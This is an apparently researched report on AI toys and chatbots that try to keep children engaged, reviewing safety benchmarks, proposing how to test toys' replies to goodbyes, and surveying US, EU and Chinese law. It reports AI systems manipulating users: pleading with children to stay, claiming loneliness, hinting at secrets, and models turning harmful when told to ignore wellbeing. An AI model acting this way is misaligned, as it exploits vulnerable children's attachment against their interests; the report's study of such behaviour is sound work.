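In 2024, Nomisha Kurian, then at the University of Cambridge, published *No, Alexa, no!*, a broader guide to child-safe AI. The paper starts from what Kurian calls the "empathy gap," which means that a language model can produce sympathetic sentences without understanding what a child feels or needs. In one case from 2021, Alexa suggested that a 10-year-old touch a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug.

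The framework consists of 28 questions for developers, teachers, parents and policymakers. They cover, for example, whether a system can understand how children speak, whether it has filters and monitoring, and whether it encourages a child to turn to a responsible adult about sensitive matters. The questions are useful early in design, when a company can still change the product cheaply, but they set no pass mark. A maker could truthfully answer that its toy encourages children to talk to adults, even if the toy also pleads with children to stay in one of every twenty goodbyes.

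### What existing tests measure

Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method for scoring the replies, to measure how often a model misbehaves. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes a category called "user retention," which covers attempts to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, rather than responses to goodbyes. The 14 models tested did this in an average of 77% of replies, with rates ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke such behavior. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

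All 368 prompts in INTIMA concern emotional bonds. Kaffee and colleagues based them on posts by users who described ChatGPT as a companion. In 2025 they tested four models and used another language model to judge whether each reply encouraged companionship or set limits. All four encouraged companionship more often than they set limits, and the limits became rarer when the user sounded more vulnerable. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the measures with three judging models, which gave three different ratings in about 1.6% of cases. This suggests the ratings are consistent, though the three models could share a bias.

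HumaneBench tests whether models protect users' wellbeing, with principles that include respect for attention and healthy relationships, according to Built In. It covered 15 models on 800 scenarios, first under normal conditions, then with instructions to prioritize wellbeing, and then with instructions to disregard it. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* reports that two thirds of the models turned harmful when told to disregard wellbeing. Only four held up, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This matters for toys because a model that behaves well by default may not do so when instructed to play a character such as a lonely dragon.

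A newer test, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), checks for "engagement hooks," meaning any tactic that prolongs a conversation or encourages return visits beyond what the user asked for. The most capable models did not always have the fewest violations, and letting models reason for longer did not reduce them. A toy maker therefore can't rely on a better model alone to solve the problem.

Chatbot safety tests focused on children mostly cover dangers other than attachment. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) checked whether six models refused unsafe or inappropriate requests, and found that the results varied greatly with the instructions each model was given. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) tested leading chatbots on safety for children and teenagers, and found serious failures.

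*SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains prompts for three age groups, including birth to six. Of the 282 prompts for that group, 40 concern over-reliance on an AI companion and 43 concern a need to express emotion, while 134 concern imitating games. (The paper reports a total of 1,283 prompts, but its breakdown adds up to 1,186.) Models that scored higher on interactivity tended to score lower on suitability for the child's age. Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, ranked first among the 47 models. Since the team tested only small and medium-sized models, the ranking is weak evidence about the models behind current products.

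KORA has the most recent results that include attachment. The models in Herlin's comparison averaged 27% on parasocial attachment, one of their lowest scores. In KORA's test of 11 apps, 47% of 1,144 conversations failed. One app replied "I'd choose you every day" when a simulated 10-year-old said that no one understood her.

| Test | Ages covered | Does it test emotional bonds? |
|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | None specified | Yes, in the user-retention and anthropomorphism categories |
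| INTIMA | None specified, based on posts by ChatGPT users | Yes, throughout |
| HumaneBench | None specified, with some scenarios about teenagers | Partly |
| MinorBench | Schoolchildren | No, it tests refusal of unsafe requests |
| Safe-Child-LLM | 7 to 17 | No, it mainly tests unsafe requests |
| SproutBench | 0 to 18 | Partly |
| KORA, models | 7 to 17 | Partly, as one of 25 risks |
| KORA, apps | 10 to 17 | Partly, as one of 26 risks |

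Only SproutBench has prompts for children under seven, and none of these tests is designed to measure how an agent responds when a preschooler says goodbye. Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories in 17 safety systems and benchmarks, including several for children, and found no category for a child who reports that another person is hurting her.

### How many goodbyes are enough?

A test of goodbyes would be easy to build. A tester could say goodbye to a toy 200 times, in varied words, and count how often it pleads with them to stay. Even if it never does, its true rate of pleading, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of 200 harmless replies in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.015. The tester could therefore say with 95% confidence only that the toy pleads in fewer than about 1.5% of its replies to goodbyes.

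A child who says goodbye three times a day does so 1,095 times a year, so at a rate of 1.5% she would hear about 16 pleas a year. To lower that limit to one plea a year, the tester would need about 3,300 goodbyes without a plea. Software can send that many typed goodbyes to the language model in an afternoon, but testing the physical toy would take much longer.

The scoring has to be reliable too. If the person or model scoring the replies misses one plea in five, the true rate could still be about 1.9%, or 20 pleas a year, even when all 200 replies appear harmless. People should therefore read a sample of the replies, including some pleas planted to test the scorer.

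A passing result also applies only to the version tested. Herlin reports that GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 both scored lower on child safety than the earlier GPT-5.2. A company that rents its model would have to repeat the test after every model update and every change to its own instructions.

### Long conversations and real children's speech

Tests need to include goodbyes after long sessions, because more goodbyes after short chats won't reveal pleas that occur only after long play. Suppose a toy pleads only after more than half an hour of play, and then in 20% of its replies to goodbyes. If one goodbye in 20 follows such a session, the child would hear about 11 pleas a year. A tester who always leaves after two minutes would hear none in 3,300 attempts, whereas 200 goodbyes after long sessions would reveal about 40.

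When Arif and colleagues simulated longer conversations with children aged 7 to 11, the quality of the models' replies fell by as much as 0.96 points on a five-point scale as the conversations went on. KORA acknowledges that its short conversations can't capture a bond that builds over weeks. A toy with a memory therefore needs a test that runs over many simulated days, includes goodbyes at different points, and gives the toy details from earlier sessions to use.

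Simulated children make such long tests practical, but they may not talk like real ones. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) compared its simulated children with CHILDES, a large collection of transcripts of real children's speech, before using them in 1,200 conversations. That is better than asking a model to "act like a four-year-old" without checking the result. Still, transcripts leave out mumbling, background noise and the moment when a child walks away.

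Real children also ask questions that adult testers may not think of. Xiao and colleagues found that 61% of the messages children aged 7 to 9 sent to their ToyTalk characters probed the toy. The children most often asked who it was, but they also tested what it remembered and what kind of relationship it would claim with them. When an answer seemed wrong, they typically corrected the toy, persisted or tested it again. A benchmark that includes the question "are you real?" only once would miss a toy that answers truthfully the first time but changes its answer by the third. Tests should also cover what a toy says about other products. Dangol and colleagues noticed that Curio's toys often call one another friends, which led children to ask about those friendships.

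Speech recognition needs its own test, because AI toys often miss what children say and struggle with different speech patterns, according to Common Sense Media. A toy that follows its goodbye rule in text will break it if "bye-bye, bear" is misrecognized as a request for a story about a bear. With parents' permission, researchers could record a few dozen children aged three to eight saying goodbye in their own words, including children with accents or speech difficulties. They could then play the recordings to each toy through a loudspeaker, at different distances and with a television on, and count how often the toy follows the rule.

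## What do laws, retailers and model providers now require?

Most rules for AI toys concern what a toy talks about or what happens to its recordings. In most places, a toy that avoids dangerous subjects and protects its data may still tell a child that it will be sad when she leaves. California has gone furthest of any American state toward forbidding this, with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. One bans the sale of toys with companion chatbots for four years, and the other restricts how such chatbots may behave toward anyone under 18.

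### Bans on selling AI toys

California's pause on AI toys, Senate Bill 867, bans making, selling or stocking for sale any toy that includes a companion chatbot, according to the text on GovBuddy's legislation-tracking page, *SB 867* (2026). The bill sets no start date, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California bills signed the year before. It expires on January 1, 2031. Families may keep the toys they own, because the ban on possession applies only to people who intend to sell.

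A toy, in this law, is a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. Printing "13+" on the box therefore doesn't exempt a plush dinosaur. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses much as a person would, adapts to the user and can satisfy social needs. The definition mentions human-like traits and the ability to keep up a relationship from one conversation to the next. It has three exemptions:

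- bots used only for customer service and similar business purposes
- video-game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses

SB 867 is aimed at relationships more than content, so a toy that works as a companion is illegal to sell even if it never says anything unsuitable. A toy that tells one story, remembers nothing and doesn't present itself as a friend might be legal, depending on whether a court reads the ability to sustain a relationship as a requirement for the ban to apply or as just one example of how a chatbot meets social needs. The ban doesn't cover a chatbot app on a tablet, even if it encourages attachment, because an app is not a physical product.

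Other lawmakers have proposed broader bans. New York's SB 9408 would prohibit the sale of "chatbot toys" and set up a committee after four years to study their effects on children (The Toy Association's *AI in toys state and federal updates*). Public Citizen, a consumer group, has written a model state bill that would prohibit all AI toys (Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy*). In the U.S. Congress, H.R. 8382 would ban making, importing or selling children's toys and child care articles that contain an AI chatbot, starting 180 days after enactment. Its sponsor, Blake Moore, introduced it in April 2026, citing "addictive and unpredictable engagement patterns" along with privacy and explicit content (Office of Congressman Blake Moore's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026)).

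### Rules on how a chatbot behaves

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires every operator to have a protocol for handling talk of suicide and self-harm. An operator who knows that a user is a minor must also disclose that the user is talking to AI, take steps against sexual content, and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. A toy could comply and still plead with a child to stay at every goodbye, and a five-year-old might have to play for three hours before hearing a reminder.

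SB 243 as signed has no clause against unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use. BillTrack50's *Companion chatbots* (2025) says the bill prevents such rewards, but that summary probably reflects an earlier version.

The second bill that Newsom signed in September 2026, SB 1119, deals with retention-seeking directly. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop a companion chatbot from doing 14 things to a child. It also sets limits that only a parent can change. No court has interpreted the law yet, so this table gives only a plain reading of it:

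| What the chatbot does | Position under SB 1119 |
|---|---|
| Pleads with a child to stay | Prohibited, if leaving counts as taking a break |
| Says it will be lonely without her | Prohibited, as a claim to be capable of emotion |
| Says she needs to come back often | Prohibited |
| Asks for a purchase to keep the friendship going | Prohibited |
| Says it understands her because of their special bond | Prohibited |
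| Hints at one more secret | Unclear |
| Gives a bonus for daily use | Unclear |
| Uses memories of earlier conversations | Off by default |
| Sends push notifications | Off by default |
| Talks for over an hour at a stretch, or two hours a day | Blocked by default |

The most important gap is that a chatbot can still hint that it has one more secret to tell, since it can do so without claiming feelings or mentioning a break. In the companion-app experiments, this tactic kept adults in the conversation longest. The rule against claiming emotion may also be too broad, because the law makes no exception for pretend play. A story character that says it is afraid of a storm would seem to break the rule as clearly as a toy that says it will miss the child.

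For the first six months of 2027, California will also have fewer rules about how chatbots treat children than it had in 2026. On January 1, SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminder, but the new duties don't begin until July 1.

SB 867 will keep new companion toys off sale, but SB 1119 also appears to cover toys already sold. It defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California, so its duties appear to apply to a company whose servers still run an older toy there. From July 2027, an operator must assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. It must cite the public benchmarks it consulted and, if it used no other tests, explain why. That explanation could be difficult for a toy maker, because few existing benchmarks contain anything for children under seven.

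Enforcement is weaker for small companies and for minor harms. Independent safety audits start in 2029, but operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, an exemption that probably covers most makers of AI toys. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue only over actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress," which would not include a child missing dinner because her toy pleaded with her.

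Bills in other states take different approaches. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced in 2026. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* sorts such bills by whether they address manipulative features, only extreme harms, or data privacy. An Alabama bill on manipulative features failed. Arizona's legislature passed a bill limited to extreme harms, but the governor vetoed it.

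Congress has passed no comparable law. The GUARD Act would prevent children from becoming attached to AI companions by banning companies from providing these products to minors. It would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026 (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), but the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. Civil liberties and privacy groups object that the bill's language is too broad (The Record, *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*).

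Another Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, would instead require "family accounts" that let parents control a child's use, and would limit manipulative features (Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026)). In August 2026 a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, the bills conflict with a package the House has already passed, which several senators call "toothless."

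China's national rules on humanlike AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued them as interim measures in April 2026, following a December 2025 draft. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace social contact or induce dependence. It required emotional companions to offer an easy way to exit, not obstruct users who wanted to leave, and stop promptly when asked. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. These rules would cover an agent that hints at one more secret to keep a child from leaving better than California's law does, because they depend on whether the agent obstructs the exit, not on what it claims to feel. But only the final measures bind providers, and their wording may differ from the draft's.

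### Exploitation and harm in European law

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, which is fairly close to the philosophical idea of exploitation. The ban covers systems with "the objective, or the effect," of materially distorting someone's behavior, so a company can break it without meaning to. It has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

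However, the distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A toy that delays bedtime by two minutes falls well short of this. According to the Act's introductory recitals, harm can accumulate over time, so a regulator could argue that months of pleading by a toy damaged a child's sleep or friendships. The regulator would need long-term evidence that researchers have not yet collected.

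Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* states that the EU AI Act bans "voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children." EU institutions have used that phrase as an example to explain Article 5, but the article itself doesn't mention toys. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines do, describing a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges. They also describe a game that uses AI to personalize unpredictable rewards so that children play compulsively. The game is closer to retention-seeking, and its inclusion suggests that the Commission regards compulsive use as a possible significant harm.

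The EU's new toy safety regulation, Regulation 2025/2509, requires makers to assess a toy's hazards before sale, including, where relevant, the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health. Those risks could include emotional dependence, but the regulation sets no threshold for it and doesn't specify how to measure it. The regulation doesn't apply until August 2030, when a child who is three today will be nearly seven.

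American toy regulators have less power over such harms. The Consumer Product Safety Commission told Congress in 2026 that it lacks explicit authority to evaluate mental or emotional hazards, according to the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026). Federal toy standards cover dangers such as choking, lead and fire, but not the AI inside a toy. Senators Tammy Duckworth and Lisa Murkowski's bill on AI toys, the *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026*, passed committee in August 2026. It would order a study and give federal agencies up to two years to write a joint action plan, but would not itself stop a toy from pleading with a child (Office of Senator Duckworth, 2026).

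### Privacy law and the federal inquiry

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is the main American law that already binds makers of AI toys. A company that runs an online service for children under 13 must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information, including recordings of the child's voice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law and updated its rules in 2025. Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes, which include a ban on keeping children's data indefinitely.

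COPPA applies when a toy records a child saying goodbye, but it does not regulate what the toy says back. In 2023 the FTC proposed requiring a parent's consent before companies used certain data to send children notifications encouraging them to return, but it left that proposal out of the final rules.

Brookings points out that even when a toy complies with COPPA, parents can be unsure how the company stores or reuses the data. Consent can also be a poor safeguard, because some AI toys stop working if parents refuse data collection, according to Public Citizen. Parents may have to make that choice after their child has unwrapped the toy.

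In September 2025 the FTC opened a broader inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement, develop characters, and test for harm to children. Those are the right questions for learning whether a company has optimized a chatbot for engagement, but none of the seven companies is primarily a toy maker. The FTC is conducting a study, not prosecuting the companies, and does not appear to have published its findings.

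### What retailers have done

Stores can act faster than legislatures. After PIRG's November 2026 tests, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys that had failed. *Amazon acknowledges that AI toys for kids is a dangerous wild west* (Ulanoff, 2026) reports that in early December Amazon was going further, removing many AI toys and introducing strict checks for new ones. Ulanoff compares these checks to Amazon's screening of fire extinguishers and life jackets.

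A laboratory can test a life jacket against an established buoyancy standard, but there is no federal standard for the AI in a toy. If Amazon's checks concentrate on the explicit content and dangerous advice that led to the withdrawals, a toy could pass them and still tell a child who says goodbye that it will be lonely. A retailer could check for this by asking makers for the results of a few hundred tests in which someone says goodbye to the toy.

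In Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026), consumer advocates urge states to ban AI toys. They don't think stores should make these decisions. Amazon can reverse its policy at any time, and toy makers can still use their own websites to sell toys that Amazon rejects.

### Age limits set by model providers

Many AI toys run on models from companies that don't let young children use the companies' own chatbots. PIRG pointed out this mismatch in its March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*. Public Citizen also notes that most of these providers exclude children under 13 from their own platforms, while other companies pay to put the models into toys.

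A provider's age limit for its chatbot applies to the person who opens an account. A toy maker pays to use the model as a developer, under separate terms that the child never sees. These terms vary by provider. In 2025, Google's terms for developers using its Gemini models prohibited apps aimed at people under 18, Anthropic allowed developers to serve minors if they added safeguards, and OpenAI relied on its general usage policies.

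A provider may find such rules hard to enforce because it receives text from the toy company's servers, and that text doesn't have to show that the speaker is four. In the best-known case, OpenAI acted on outside evidence. It suspended the toy maker FoloToy in November 2025 for violating OpenAI's policies, after PIRG reported that the company's toy bear, Kumma, had discussed sexual practices. Even so, Kumma was available for PIRG to test again a year later.

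OpenAI acted over content. Its rules for model behavior also discourage fostering emotional dependence, but no provider appears to have publicly suspended a toy maker because its product pleaded with children not to leave. Providers have an obvious reason to act when testers publish explicit conversations, but the harm in sad goodbyes only becomes apparent when someone counts how often they happen.

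### A ban, standards or parents' choice

Supporters of a ban argue that children shouldn't be test subjects for an unproven product. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen compares the toys to adult strangers, whom parents would not leave alone to talk with a young child. Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 867, describes it as a pause that gives lawmakers time to set safety rules (Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*). California's pediatricians supported the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

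Some of the evidence for the ban concerns other products and ages. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet from the bill's sponsor, opens with a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming a romantic relationship with a chatbot. His death is a strong reason to regulate companion apps for teenagers, but it is little evidence of how a four-year-old responds to a talking bear. The better argument for a pause is that nobody knows the long-term effects, and children don't need these toys, so parents can easily wait a few years.

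Retailers and a business group that campaigns on lawsuits opposed California's SB 867, according to the Legislature's analysis. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* that an earlier version, which applied to products for anyone under 18, could have covered tutoring tools. Lawmakers lowered the age to 16, which only partly addresses the objection. The foundation also argues that a temporary ban merely postpones the problem. That criticism is fair, because SB 867 doesn't require anyone to conduct research or write a standard before the ban expires.

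Supporters of standards want rules for which toys are acceptable. Brookings recommends regulating what data a toy collects, how it responds to a child's emotions or confusion, and whether it adds to the child's relationships with people. The Cambridge researchers who watched children play with Gabbo have also called for safety standards. A standard could permit a storytelling toy with a clear ending and exclude one that claims to be lonely. But if it tested only for forbidden words, it would approve clingy toys that avoided them. Labels can be similarly unreliable, since some cuddly toys are marked "13+".

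The case for leaving the choice to parents is that families differ. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to Congress deciding how parents should supervise chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) favors parental controls, industry standards and narrow safeguards, and warns that dozens of different state laws would be hard to comply with and might not protect children.

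Technology companies have taken different positions on different bills. OpenAI backed SB 1119, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) found companies trying to shape state laws to exempt some of their main products. An exemption for general-purpose assistants, for example, would matter more as voice assistants begin to converse as freely as toys do.

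Parental choice also depends on controls that work. PIRG tested the Miko 3 robot's paid time limits in 2025 and found that they had no effect. Even a policy that leaves the decision to families therefore needs someone to test whether the off switch, time limit and usage report work as advertised.
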